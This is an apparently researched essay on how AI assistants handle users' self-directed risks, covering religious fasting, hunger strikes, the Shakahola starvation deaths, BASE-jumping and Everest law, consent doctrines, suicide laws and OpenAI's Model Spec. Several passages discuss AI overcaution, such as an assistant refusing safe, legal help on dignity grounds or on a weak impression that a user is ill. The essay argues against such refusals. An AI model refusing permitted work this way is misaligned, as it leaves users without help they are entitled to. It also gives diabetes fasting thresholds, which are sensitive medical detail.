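The original article gives 3.5 in some places as the start of the moderate range, but its authors later confirmed that they meant 3.25, as Polat and colleagues explain. An assistant that relies only on the article could fail to categorize a patient who scores 3.25.

The score is useful but rough. When 312 specialists applied the 2021 version to 26 scenarios, their accuracy ranged from 33% to 85%, and they disagreed most about moderate cases. Higher scores were associated with more hypoglycaemia in a study of 659 patients, but researchers in Malaysia found the score poorly calibrated. In Bangladesh, 71% of high-risk patients fasted and few had complications, so the score may exaggerate the danger for some people with type 2 diabetes. An underestimate could also do harm,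 because under the matching religious guidance, an observant Muslim rated "low risk" must fast.

The risk of fasting depends partly on where a person lives and what work they do, so the right warning can vary even under a single standard. A dawn-to-sunset fast in June lasts much longer in Oslo than in Jakarta, and fasting is more dangerous for a builder than for a clerk.

Doctors who use the guidelines keep helping patients who reject their advice. The International Diabetes Federation's *IDF-DAR Diabetes and Ramadan Practical Guidelines 2021* (2021) accept that many exempt people "will fast anyway" and call it paramount that they get proper guidance and care. A doctor tells a high-risk patient plainly that fasting is unsafe. If the patient still intends to fast, the doctor adjusts the medication, plans blood sugar checks and agrees with the patient on when to stop. The usual advice is to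 break the fast at once if blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) or rises above 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L), or if the patient feels unwell. Some patients avoid checking because they believe a finger prick breaks the fast, but most Islamic scholars hold that it does not.

When a user who takes insulin asks how to prepare for Ramadan, an assistant should explain that fasting could be dangerous, mention the religious exemption for illness, and urge them to see their doctor about doses well before the month begins. It can also explain when to break the fast. It should leave setting the insulin doses to the doctor, who has the patient's records. If the assistant refused to discuss fasting, a determined user might fast on their usual dose.

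### Yom Kippur and the Orthodox fasts

Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, lasts about 25 hours, and observant adults neither eat nor drink. As with the Sabbath, Jewish law obliges people to break the fast if keeping it would endanger their lives. If a sick person says they need food, the Talmud requires others to feed them even if a hundred doctors disagree. If a doctor says the patient needs food and the patient denies it, the doctor's view prevails. Secular consent law has no equivalent to this rule, under which a patient can overrule a doctor only by choosing the safer option.

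Rabbis sometimes tell a patient to eat and drink small measured amounts at intervals to minimize the breach of the fast. A patient who would refuse a full meal may accept this, so it is worth mentioning to an observant user who should not fast. The assistant can also suggest asking a rabbi and a doctor before the day.

Orthodox Christians fast on many more days, roughly 180 a year for the strictly observant, but mostly by giving up meat, dairy and eggs. This is a vegan diet, which carries little immediate risk for most adults. Ethiopian Orthodox Christians often also eat and drink nothing until the afternoon, which poses some of the same dangers as Ramadan fasting for a person on insulin. Churches commonly relax the rules for people who are ill, pregnant or very young, and a priest can adapt them to an individual. A user who says "I'm fasting for Lent" could be eating a vegan diet or eating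 nothing until the afternoon, and an assistant should find out which before it warns them.

### The Jain fast to death

These fasts all end with a meal, but some Jains take a vow, known as Santhara or Sallekhana, to give up food and eventually water until they die. Under Jain teaching, the vow is mainly for people close to death from old age or incurable illness, and they should seek a teacher's permission. Jains believe a person should undertake Santhara slowly, openly and calmly, and they distinguish it from suicide, which they see as a violent act of passion or despair.

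Nikhil Soni, a lawyer in Jaipur, asked the Rajasthan High Court in 2006 to treat the Jain fast of Santhara as suicide, arguing among other things that families could press old people into it. On 10 August 2015 the court ruled in his favour. It found no proof that Santhara was an essential practice of the Jain religion, and held that the constitutional guarantee of religious freedom therefore did not protect it. It told the state to treat the fast as attempted suicide and anyone who assisted as an abettor. After large protests by Jains, the Supreme Court stayed the ruling on 31 August. Ten years later it had still not decided the appeals, and the stay has allowed the practice to continue.

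Part of the ruling's legal basis has since disappeared, because the penal code that India brought into force in July 2024 contains no general offence of attempting suicide. Abetting suicide is still a crime, so if the High Court's view eventually prevailed, relatives and monks would face most of the risk of prosecution. The Supreme Court's decision in Harish Rana's case gives defenders of Santhara only limited support, because ordinary food, unlike tube feeding, is not medical treatment.

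Soni's worry about families is hard to dismiss. An old woman whose relatives have already announced her vow, and whose neighbours come to honour her, may find it humiliating to ask for food. In March 2025 a three-year-old girl with a brain tumour died in Indore after her parents had her take the vow, and a child so young cannot consent to it. If a user says that his grandmother wants to take Santhara, an assistant can explain the legal position, suggest a palliative-care doctor, and ask whether she could start eating again without shame, but it need not supply a schedule for the fast.

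### Hunger strikes and force-feeding

Indian officials treated a political fast differently. Irom Sharmila refused food from 2000 to 2016 to protest a law giving soldiers special powers in parts of the country, including her home state of Manipur. Police repeatedly arrested her for attempted suicide, and medical staff fed her through a tube in her nose, although she insisted that she wanted to live. The new penal code still punishes attempting suicide to compel or restrain a public servant, so a hunger striker could be committing a crime even though a Jain who eats just as little is not.

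Most hunger strikers want a concession and do not want to die. They accept a growing risk of death because that risk puts pressure on the authorities. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, adopted the *WMA Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* in 1991 and last made a major revision in 2017. Under the declaration, doctors should not force treatment on strikers who refuse it, and force-feeding against an informed and voluntary refusal is unjustifiable. A refusal that strikers made while competent still counts after they lose competence.

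The Declaration gives equal weight to whether the refusal reflects what the striker wants. It warns that strikers' true wishes "may not be as clear as they appear" and that a decision made under threats, peer pressure or coercion lacks moral force. Prisoners on a collective strike may be under pressure from the guards and from one another. A doctor therefore needs to talk to each of them alone, and more than once, because someone who meant to fast for a week may not know how to stop without losing face.

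Several governments permit the force-feeding that the Declaration forbids. American staff at Guantánamo Bay force-fed detainees, and a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2014) attributes the Declaration's 2006 revision largely to events there. In Israel, a 2015 law lets a judge authorise the force-feeding of a prisoner whose life is in danger. In *Israeli Premier urged to Reconsider Proposed Law Allowing Forced Feeding* (2014), the World Medical Association had urged the prime minister to reconsider the bill, and the Israeli Medical Association told its members not to take part. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) explains that the European Court of Human Rights accepts life-saving force-feeding as part of the state's duty to protect life. In 2005, however, the court found that Ukraine had tortured a prisoner by force-feeding him without showing a medical need.

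These governments also have their own reasons to keep a striker alive, since a death in custody can cause riots and embarrassment abroad, so force-feeding is only partly paternalistic. An assistant has no such stake in the protest, and can give a striker or a worried relative honest information about the danger without judging the cause. Eating again after a long fast can itself be fatal, which people often don't realize, so the striker should end the fast under medical supervision.

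### The Shakahola deaths

The women in the Kenyan prison had followed Paul Mackenzie, a preacher who told his congregation to starve to meet Jesus before the world ended. Members of his Good News International Church moved to a settlement in Shakahola forest, near the Kenyan coast, where investigators began finding mass graves in 2023. On 19 October 2026 the High Court convicted Mackenzie and 28 others of murdering 190 children and one adult. The judge rejected the defence that the victims had "voluntarily fasted to death", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). She later sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison and found that people at the settlement had used violence on children who resisted fasting or tried to escape, allAfrica reported.

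The deaths of adults raise a harder question about responsibility. On 27 November a magistrate convicted Mackenzie of the manslaughter of 123 adult followers, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026). A defence lawyer objected, "Why should one person be held responsible for the individual choices of others?" The magistrate answered that Mackenzie had directed followers to fast, set the order in which they would die, and sent them to secluded places to do it. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman reported in *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026) that the court found a suicide pact.

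A pact implies some kind of agreement, so the verdict does not establish that every adult was there against their will. But the followers made their choice in a forest, away from anyone who might have contradicted their preacher. Prosecutors have also accused him of using enforcers to stop people leaving, CTV News reported in *Kenya starvation cult preacher to be charged over 52 more deaths*. The plan was for children to die first, and parents whose children had already starved may have found it almost unbearable to conclude that the preacher was wrong.

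Their faith persisted after they left the forest. Citizen Digital's *Shakahola cult* reported that 65 survivors refused meals at a rescue centre in June 2023 and that prosecutors charged them with attempted suicide. The prosecution wanted them in prison, where staff would assess them and make them eat. The judge chose rehabilitation, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Kenya cult members in court for attempted suicide*. A Kenyan court struck down the offence of attempted suicide in January 2025. In *Survivors of Doomsday Starvation Cult Testify Against Pastor and 93 Associates*, Shipeta Mathias, a rights worker who had gone to the forest, recalled that rescuers had to pretend Jesus had sent them before some people would eat.

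These survivors could have given a clear religious reason for fasting, and it would probably have been sincere, so sincerity is not enough to show that a choice is free. An assistant that accepted any mention of God as proof of a considered decision would have offered them only good wishes.

### Telling observance from coercion or illness

No single sign is conclusive. The table lists the signs an assistant could plausibly notice or ask about, and the main reason each may mislead.

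| Sign | What it suggests | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The fast has a fixed end, and the person looks forward to eating then | Observance | Fairly good for Ramadan, Yom Kippur and Lent; no use for Santhara or a hunger strike |
| The person would stop if they became ill | Observance | Good if true, but many sincere believers refuse an exemption, so a "no" proves little |
| Someone else decides when they may eat, or would punish them for stopping | Coercion | The strongest sign here, though a frightened or devoted person may deny it |
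| A leader or relative keeps them from family, doctors or a phone | Coercion | Strong if they cannot leave; weak if they have chosen a short retreat |
| They dread eating when the fast ends, or vomit or exercise to make up for it | Eating disorder | Fairly strong, but people often hide it |
| They want to lose weight | Dieting or an eating disorder | Weak alone, since many healthy people hope to lose weight while fasting |
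| They add secret fasts that their religion does not ask for | Eating disorder or depression | Moderate; many Muslims and Christians keep voluntary fasts privately |
| They explain their reasons calmly and fluently | Very little | Poor, because a rehearsed belief can sound like a considered one |

The categories can overlap. In 2014, Turkish doctors described six adolescents whose eating disorders seemed to have begun or worsened with Ramadan fasting. They were both sincerely religious and ill, so it would have been a mistake to attribute their fasting to only one of the two.

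Even a tested questionnaire makes many mistakes. SCOFF, a set of five yes-or-no questions about eating, identifies about 86% of people with an eating disorder and correctly clears about 83% of those without one, according to a 2020 meta-analysis. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who ask an assistant about fasting have an eating disorder. SCOFF would flag about 4 of those 5 and about 16 of the other 95, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. Researchers tested it mostly on young women, and it may be less accurate for an elderly man fasting for Lent. An assistant's impression from a few messages is probably less accurate still. Such an impression justifies asking a gentle question, but not refusing to help or telling the user they are ill.

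Coercion has no comparable test, and it is harder for an assistant to detect than for a prison doctor, who can send the guards out of the room before asking whether a hunger striker wants to stop. An assistant cannot see who else is reading the screen, so it should first ask whether the user is free to talk, in words that would look harmless to anyone watching.

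## Dangerous sports and other risks to oneself: how law differs

It is often hard to tell whether a person who is fasting is acting freely, but that doubt seldom arises with an experienced BASE jumper, who has usually trained for years and intends to survive. A government that wants to stop such a jumper needs another reason, such as protecting jumpers from themselves, protecting rescuers and bystanders, saving public money or managing its land. Only the first of these is paternalistic, so a ban does not by itself show that a country favours paternalism.

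### How dangerous BASE jumping and Everest are

Death rates for dangerous sports are hard to compare because researchers divide deaths by different things: the number of climbers for Everest, and usually the number of jumps for parachuting.

| Activity | Number counted | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| BASE jumping at Lauterbrunnen, Switzerland, 2007–2016 | 50,000 to 200,000 jumps (estimated) | 0.02% to 0.08% per jump |
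| BASE jumping at Kjerag, Norway, 1995–2005 | 20,850 jumps | 0.04% per jump |
| Skydiving in Sweden, 1964–2003 | about 2 million jumps | 0.0017% per jump (0.0008% in the last decade) |
| First attempts on Everest, 2006–2019 | about 3,600 climbers | about 1% per climber |

The Swiss range is wide because nobody recorded the jumps. In *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley*, Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues (2023) found 39 deaths over ten years, but they had to rely on the Swiss Base Association's guess that jumps rose from about 5,000 to 20,000 a year. The Swedish figures come from *Recreational Skydiving*, a systematic review, and the Everest figures come from a 2020 study by Raymond Huey and colleagues.

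On these numbers, a BASE jump at Kjerag was about 50 times as likely to be fatal as a Swedish skydive in the last decade of that study. *Injuries in extreme sports* gives a much lower ratio of five to eight times for death or injury, but Brodmann Maeder and colleagues apply that ratio to injuries alone. One attempt on Everest carries roughly the same risk of death as 25 BASE jumps, which a keen jumper can make in a summer.

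Advocates on both sides tend to use raw totals instead. American BASE jumpers point out in a lawsuit that eight jumpers died in national parks between 2007 and 2024, compared with almost 150 climbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *BASE Jumpers Look to Court for Chance to Take Flight in Yosemite*. That comparison shows very little, because far more people climb in the parks and jumping there is nearly always illegal.

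### The same jump in three countries

American national parks prohibit BASE jumping under a general regulation against delivering a person or object by parachute or other airborne means without a permit. The National Park Service's *Managing BASE Jumping*, a 2024 memo, tells park superintendents not to consider any application until a planning process has found the sport appropriate in their park. Most parks have never completed such a process. Lake Mead is an exception because its special regulations allow unpowered flight without a permit across most of the area.

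The rule predates BASE jumping. According to the jumpers' lawsuit, the National Park Service introduced it in 1965 to control landowners who were getting supplies by air. Yosemite issued jumping permits for two months in 1980 but ended the trial after disruptions, including a group that drove a flatbed truck through the backcountry and jumped without permits. The agency now gives safety as a reason too. Its *Three BASE Jumpers Convicted for Base Jumping in Yosemite National Park* (2025) cites visitors' safety, danger to rescuers and resource protection. Two of the three jumpers got two days in jail. One of those two, who had hit the face of El Capitan, also had to pay $458.77 towards his rescue.

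Bloomberg Law's *BASE Jumpers' Suit to Overturn National Parks Ban Dismissed* (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit against the parks' ban on 26 March 2026 because the jumpers lacked standing to sue. Their lawyers appealed, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Fifth Circuit*. The case is about whether an agency can create crimes or only Congress can, and the judge did not rule on whether adults should be free to take the risk. Jumping is generally legal on land run by another federal agency, the Bureau of Land Management.

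Switzerland has no law specifically about BASE jumping. In 2019 a member of parliament asked whether the government should ban it, and the government said no. *Base Jumping* (Paramalingam and Geser, 2023), a legal commentary whose second author heads the Swiss Base Association, summarises the government's reasons. Fewer jumpers than mountaineers were dying, jumpers rarely endangered anyone else, and a permit system would push them to jump at dusk or from unofficial sites. In 2016 the mayor of Lauterbrunnen opposed a ban on more openly anti-paternalist grounds. "Each person has to decide for himself," he said, adding that a ban on jumping would logically require one on climbing and hiking (*Swiss wingsuit hotspot won't impose ban*, The Local, 2016).

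The rules Swiss jumpers follow mainly protect other people. Jumpers buy a landing card, which compensates farmers for trampled fields, and call the local helicopter base before jumping into its airspace. Prosecutors have fined several who didn't call. Swiss accident insurance also halves an injured jumper's cash benefits, though it pays for rescue and treatment in full.

Unpaid rescue bills are a weak argument for a Swiss ban. Swissinfo's *Accidents involving foreign guests are expensive for municipalities* puts the average helicopter rescue at 3,600 francs, and Lauterbrunnen had not had to cover any such costs in recent years. In Engelberg, another resort, freeriding (skiing or snowboarding away from marked runs) was the only high-risk sport to leave the municipality with unpaid costs in ten years, and a local official said tourism brings in far more than accidents cost.

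Norway has banned parachuting from the Troll Wall since 1986, but at Kjerag, another cliff, jumpers regulate themselves. *Risiko forbudt?* (Mikkelborg, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, quotes the ban's purpose, to limit jumping that carries a high risk of accidents and endangers rescuers. Climbing the Troll Wall is still legal. In 2000 the justice ministry declined to extend the ban nationwide because it would have struggled to justify outlawing one risky sport while allowing the rest.

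Danger to rescuers is a serious reason to ban BASE jumping at some cliffs. In *BASE-jumping in Norway*, a presentation for mountain rescuers, Halvorsen (2017) explains that an injured jumper may be hanging where no climber would go, and describes rockfall during a rescue at the Troll Wall. Elsewhere the danger can be exaggerated. After three jumpers died in Aurland in the summer of 2013, the mayor wanted a ban to protect rescuers, but the rescuers involved said they had not been at risk.

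The danger to others was clearer in Chamonix, France, where the mayor banned wingsuit jumps in 2016 after a flyer crashed into a chalet. Even Espen Fadnes, a professional wingsuit jumper, told National Geographic that a ban is justified when someone crashes among civilians.

Bans can also make each jump more dangerous. In 1999 an Australian disappeared after jumping from the Troll Wall, and his friends waited about eight hours before telling the police. They refused to help locate him for fear of punishment, and searchers took 45 days to find his body. Jumpers in Yosemite often go at dawn or dusk to avoid rangers. Mikkelborg accepts that a general ban would probably reduce the number of jumps, so it could still save lives overall. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

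An assistant should tell users about the laws that apply to them. If a skydiver asks how to start BASE jumping, it should say that jumping in Yosemite could lead to jail and that jumping in Lauterbrunnen requires a call to the heliport. Neither fact changes how dangerous the jump is or how prepared the skydiver needs to be.

### Nepal's rules for Everest

Nepal lets people take a much larger risk on Everest, but it supervises and charges them. Since September 2025 a foreigner's permit for the spring season has cost $15,000, up from $11,000. Rules introduced that year forbid solo climbs of mountains above 8,000 metres and require one guide for every two climbers. A bill introduced in 2025 would also require Everest climbers to have climbed a 7,000-metre peak in Nepal first.

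The motives behind these rules are mixed. Requiring a guide may save an exhausted client, but it also creates work for Nepalis, and requiring a qualifying climb would bring money to less popular mountains. Climbing Everest also puts other people at risk. Nepali workers carry loads and fix ropes for paying clients, and an avalanche killed 16 of them in 2014. Requiring clients to be experienced could protect workers who would otherwise have to rescue them.

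In 2017 Nepal's government barred blind people and double amputees from climbing its mountains, the country's most plainly paternalistic rule, but the Supreme Court blocked the ban the following year. Hari Budha Magar, a former soldier who had lost both legs above the knee in Afghanistan, climbed Everest in 2023. The government had used disability as a proxy for incompetence. With an experience requirement, it would at least have assessed what each climber could do.

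### Helping someone take a risk in German law

In Germany, an instructor or a friend who lends equipment generally commits no crime by helping someone endanger themselves, if that person takes the risk freely and responsibly.

In 1984, Germany's Federal Court of Justice established that someone who helps another person freely risk their own life does not commit a homicide offence if that person dies. The defendant had bought syringes so that he and a friend could inject the friend's heroin, and the friend died. German law did not punish suicide, or helping with a freely chosen one, so the judges reasoned that it could not punish someone for helping with an act that was merely risky.

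The doctrine applies only if the person taking the risk is capable of a responsible decision, which excludes young children and people who are too ill or intoxicated to judge the danger. A helper may be guilty if he or she understands the danger better than the person taking the risk, or fails to get help afterwards. In 2015 the court upheld the conviction of a host who had left a dangerous drug within his guests' reach and then did too little when one of them collapsed. Separate offences, such as supplying illegal drugs, still apply.

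The helper must also leave control of the dangerous act to the other person. In 2008, the court held the drivers in an illegal road race liable for a passenger's death because he had no control over the cars, even though he had willingly taken part. Paramalingam and Geser apply similar reasoning under Swiss law to tandem BASE jumps, in which a paying passenger, often with no parachuting experience, is strapped to the jumper. They think a surviving jumper would probably face prosecution if the passenger died. Lauterbrunnen, which defends solo jumping, wanted to end tandem jumps, according to Le News' *Swiss town wants to end tandem base jumping* (2024).

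This doctrine is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, and it suits an assistant fairly well because a skydiver who asks for advice is still the one who decides whether to jump and who makes the jump. The most useful part is the limit on helpers with superior knowledge. An assistant that sees a danger the user has apparently missed should point it out before helping, wherever the user lives. However, the doctrine concerns individuals' criminal guilt and does not settle what an AI company owes its users.

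### When consent is not enough

Some courts have restricted consensual acts for reasons that have little to do with danger. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an air mattress while he wore protective clothing. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned the show in 1991. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995, holding that respect for human dignity is part of public order and that Wackenheim's consent and safety equipment made no difference.

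Wackenheim replied that work was scarce for people like him, and that his dignity lay in having a job. He complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing among other things that the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the committee found no discrimination, reasoning that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because only they were being thrown.

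One defence of the ban is that the spectacle harms others by encouraging contempt for other people with dwarfism, who never agreed to it. The French court went further and treated dignity as something a person cannot waive even on his own behalf. An assistant that adopted this principle could refuse to help a user with something safe and legal on the grounds that the activity is degrading, and the user could not overcome the refusal by showing that they understood the risk.

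The English case of *R v Brown* (1993) concerned a group of men who had injured one another during consensual sadomasochistic sex. None had needed hospital treatment. The House of Lords upheld their convictions by three votes to two, holding that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm unless the activity falls within a recognised exception, such as surgery, tattooing or organised sport. The majority worried about infection, injuries getting out of hand and the corruption of young men. Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought the question was whether the criminal law should reach private sexual conduct at all. In 1997, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the men's right to private life.

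Boxing is the obvious difficulty for the majority. A boxer may lawfully try to knock an opponent unconscious, and some boxers suffer permanent brain damage, so English law does not simply rank activities by risk. In a 2004 case about a sadomasochistic killing, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held instead that consent fails when the act creates a concrete danger of death, and that the sexual motive does not in itself make the act unlawful. That test is easier to defend because it would treat two equally dangerous activities alike even if judges admired one and disliked the other.

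### Motorcycle helmets and turbans

Britain varies one protective rule by religion. It made motorcycle helmets compulsory in 1973, and Sikhs whose faith requires a turban protested that they could no longer ride. Parliament exempted turban-wearing Sikhs in 1976. The risk they take is considerable. A 2008 Cochrane review estimated that helmets reduce the chance of death by 42% among motorcyclists who crash.

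In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry attacked exemptions of this kind, which cover Sikhs but not riders who love the wind in their hair. He argued that if the danger is serious enough to justify forcing everyone to wear a helmet, it should usually justify forcing Sikhs too, and that if people should be free to run the risk for religious reasons, they should be free to run it for other reasons.

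The best reply is that lawmakers setting a helmet rule weigh the danger against the burden of complying, which is much heavier for some people. Most riders lose a little comfort, while an observant Sikh has to give up either riding or a religious duty. This resembles Feinberg's point that how much a goal is worth depends on the person, although Parliament applied the idea to a whole group. A Sikh who doesn't wear a turban must still wear a helmet, so the exemption depends on religious practice, not ancestry.

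British law also shifts some of the cost of an injury to the person who took the risk. Turban-wearing Sikhs may go without hard hats in most workplaces, but a Sikh who is hurt while not wearing one can generally recover compensation only for the injuries he would have suffered with it on.

Courts elsewhere have been less accommodating. An Ontario judge rejected Baljinder Badesha's religious defence to a helmet fine in 2008, partly because head injuries cost the public money. Ontario's government created an exemption in 2018. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2019 that a Sikh man had no general right to an exemption. It reasoned that severe head injuries can traumatise rescuers and others at the scene, and that a rider with a helmet is better able to help other victims. The man also owned a van, so he did not depend on a motorcycle.

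The German argument shows how easily a risk to oneself can be recast as a harm to others. Almost any serious accident may distress a paramedic, so the same reasoning would support restrictions on climbing too. If a Sikh user tells an assistant that he wants to ride a motorcycle in a turban, the assistant can tell him once about the law where he will be riding and the added risk, without advising him to give up his religion or his motorcycle.

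### Attempted suicide and the danger of a referral

In 2023, the World Health Organization counted at least 23 countries where attempting suicide was a crime. In 2025, lists of such countries still included Bangladesh, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. The total varies between lists because some legal codes are ambiguous and some governments rarely enforce them. Several countries have recently repealed the offence, including Pakistan in 2022 and Ghana and Malaysia in 2023.

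Researchers have found little sign that punishment deters suicide. A 2022 study of 171 countries found slightly higher suicide rates among women where suicide was a crime. This comparison cannot show that the laws caused the difference, since countries that punish suicide differ from others in many ways. An earlier study by David Lester found that recorded suicide rates rose, on average, after seven countries decriminalised suicide, but families and coroners may have become more willing to report deaths as suicides once no crime was involved. The statistics therefore cannot show whether repeal reduces deaths, but prosecution directly harms people in despair, and fear of it gives them a reason to hide.

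Laws against attempted suicide change what an assistant should do when a user is suicidal. In most countries, it is sensible to advise them to contact the emergency services. Where attempting suicide is a crime, a call that brings the police could lead to arrest, a demand for a bribe or neighbours finding out, and some hospitals have to report patients. Such laws are sometimes enforced, as when Kenyan prosecutors charged starving survivors of Shakahola.

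An assistant should find out where the user is and suggest a crisis line, a health worker or someone they trust before suggesting the police. It should not promise that a service will be confidential. If the user has already hurt themselves or is in immediate danger, medical help comes first, because the legal risk is less urgent than the risk of death. The Troll Wall jumper's friends faced a milder version of this conflict between legal risk and getting help, and their delay left searchers without information they needed.

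An AI assistant can direct users to different sources of help in different countries while showing the same level of concern everywhere. A Nigerian user needs as much protection as a Norwegian one, but may need to get it from someone else.

### The spread of assisted dying

More countries now let some adults get help to end their lives. Laws in the Netherlands and Belgium took effect in 2002, and Canada, Spain, Austria, New Zealand and every Australian state have since followed. Uruguay's parliament approved a law in October 2025. In the United States, the governor of Illinois signed one in December 2025 and the governor of New York in February 2026.

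These laws differ a great deal over who qualifies. American states require a terminal illness expected to cause death within six months. Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, but not a terminal illness. In Switzerland, helping someone to die is a crime only if the helper has selfish motives. In England, it is still punishable by up to 14 years in prison, although the House of Commons voted in June 2025 to allow it for terminally ill adults.

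Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest in principle. On 26 February 2020 it struck down a 2015 law that made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a regular service. The court held that the right to develop one's personality includes a right to a self-determined death, which covers seeking help from anyone willing to give it. A person does not have to be ill to have this right, and the state may not judge whether their reasons are good enough.

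Under the same judgment, the state must make sure that the decision is free and lasting, so Parliament may require counselling and waiting periods. Nobody has to help, and killing a person at their request remains a crime. In July 2023 Parliament rejected two bills to regulate assistance, which left the court's broad right without a detailed procedure.

An assistant can explain these laws to a user who asks what is legal, but it doesn't have to act as the helper. Even the German court protected the choice only when it is free and lasting, and an assistant has little way to check either. Someone in a temporary crisis may ask a calm legal question, so it is reasonable for the assistant to ask what prompted it. A user who sounds desperate needs the same care in Berlin as in Lagos.

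### What law reveals about a people's values

Laws are the best evidence of people's values when people have voted on them directly. In 2011 about 85% of voters in the canton of Zurich rejected a ban on assisted suicide, which is good evidence that the permissive Swiss rule had public support there. Such evidence can quickly become outdated. In Slovenia, about 55% of voters supported assisted dying in a consultative referendum in 2024. Parliament passed a law in July 2025, but about 53% of voters rejected it that November. An assistant that treated either result as the Slovenian view would have misjudged nearly half the voters.

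Many other laws were not local choices in that sense. Several former British colonies inherited the offence of attempted suicide from England, which abolished its own version in 1961. Judges established the German right to a self-determined death by overruling an elected parliament, and an agency made the American parachute rule. A ban may also be a brief reaction to a tragedy. According to Swissinfo, the canton of Bern outlawed climbing the Eiger's north face after four men died there in July 1936, then dropped the ban four months later because climbers ignored it.

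The absence of a law is also ambiguous evidence of what people think. Switzerland's tolerance of BASE jumping fits what its officials say about personal responsibility, but Swissinfo's *Could base jumping face a ban in Switzerland?* reported that some Swiss politicians wanted a ban because deaths damage the country's image. Most Swiss people may have no opinion about it.

Even a law that accurately reflects the majority's values may be a poor guide to the values of the person asking. Hardly anyone in any country wants to jump from a cliff, so a user who asks how to do it is unusual, and what others in their country think is weak evidence of how much danger that user is willing to accept.

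## What developers and regulators require of assistants today

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for doctors, park rangers and motorcyclists described so far. An assistant's answer to someone planning a dangerous fast or jump depends more directly on its developer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in detail. Governments have added duties, mostly about suicide, self-harm and children.

### How OpenAI ranks its rules

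Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority, which determine who can override it. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can override a system rule. Companies that build products on the models can override developer rules, and they or their users can explicitly override user rules. Context alone can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wanted as many rules as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

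These are the main rules that bear on risks to oneself:

| Level | Subject | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Self-harm | Never encourage or enable it; offer support, and urge immediate help if the danger is imminent |
| Root | Imminent harm | Try to prevent it, and avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if it were wrong |
| Root | Fairness | Apply the same standards to similar situations |
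| Developer | Medical, legal and financial advice | Give information but no definitive advice, and recommend a professional where appropriate |
| User | Mental health | Listen without judging, and gently suggest further support |
| Guideline | Conflict with the user's long-term goals | Mention the concern briefly, then respect the user's decision |

This table has most of the protections at the top and the clearest instruction to defer to the user at the bottom. Deference also has some support at root level, where a section on interpreting instructions lets the assistant push back politely as long as it respects the user's final decision.

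The self-harm rule can apply even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant only names hardware stores. Some such users only need a rope, but wrongly treating them as at risk does little harm.

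OpenAI's rule on imminent harm is more flexible. If a user asks for help with something that could injure or kill them, the assistant should consider how great the risk is and how much skill it takes to manage. It should recommend professional guidance to someone who has apparently never used a chainsaw. If someone is chopping vegetables with a loose grip, it should tell them the grip looks loose, and OpenAI considers it unhelpful to only recommend professional guidance in that case.

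The fairness rule comes closest to the one-standard view. Under it, the assistant should not favour anyone because of demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI's example is two identical mathematical proofs, one by Mike and one by Maria, which should get the same score. Risky choices are harder to compare. If a Muslim and an atheist have the same diabetes and both want to go without food and water until sunset, their medical risk is the same, but the fast may matter far more to one of them. The rule does not specify whether their situations count as similar.

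Under another root rule, the assistant assumes that a user who makes an ambiguous request has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". What counts as average depends on the place, as with Feinberg's presumption about normal people. OpenAI treats this assumption only as a default, so it matters most when a message is short and reveals little about the user.

### What ChatGPT may change from country to country

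In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI does not let localization override any rule above guideline level, except to comply with the law. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it. An app from a hospital or a religious charity could therefore adapt more freely, within the root and system rules.

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not become more relaxed about self-harm because a user lives in a particular country. But the guideline about long-term goals, which governs how an assistant raises a concern and when it drops the subject, can vary by place. OpenAI could in principle have ChatGPT press its concerns harder where people expect persistent advice, and more lightly where such advice seems rude. Supporters of the local-standard view would want this kind of adjustment, but the root-level instruction to respect the user's final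 decision would limit it.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how the company intends to adapt its models for particular countries. OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods. Localization "may affect language or tone" but must not change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires information to be left out, ChatGPT should state in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why, and should also identify anything added.

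That policy is clear about facts and tone, but not about the threshold for protecting a user. ChatGPT could give two users the same death rate for BASE jumping, in the same tone, and still insist on a referral for only one of them. The root rules on self-harm, imminent harm and fairness make this less likely. However, in the same post OpenAI promises AI that reflects "cultural norms and values", and it does not explain whether those include a society's attitude to risk.

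### Revisions since October 2025

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 but left the levels of authority and the localization rule unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), teenagers' safety comes first when it conflicts with other goals, and the assistant should take extra care over dangerous activities and disordered eating. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that the assistant should refuse to participate in dangerous activities and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI therefore uses age to vary both the threshold for protection and the people the assistant suggests consulting.

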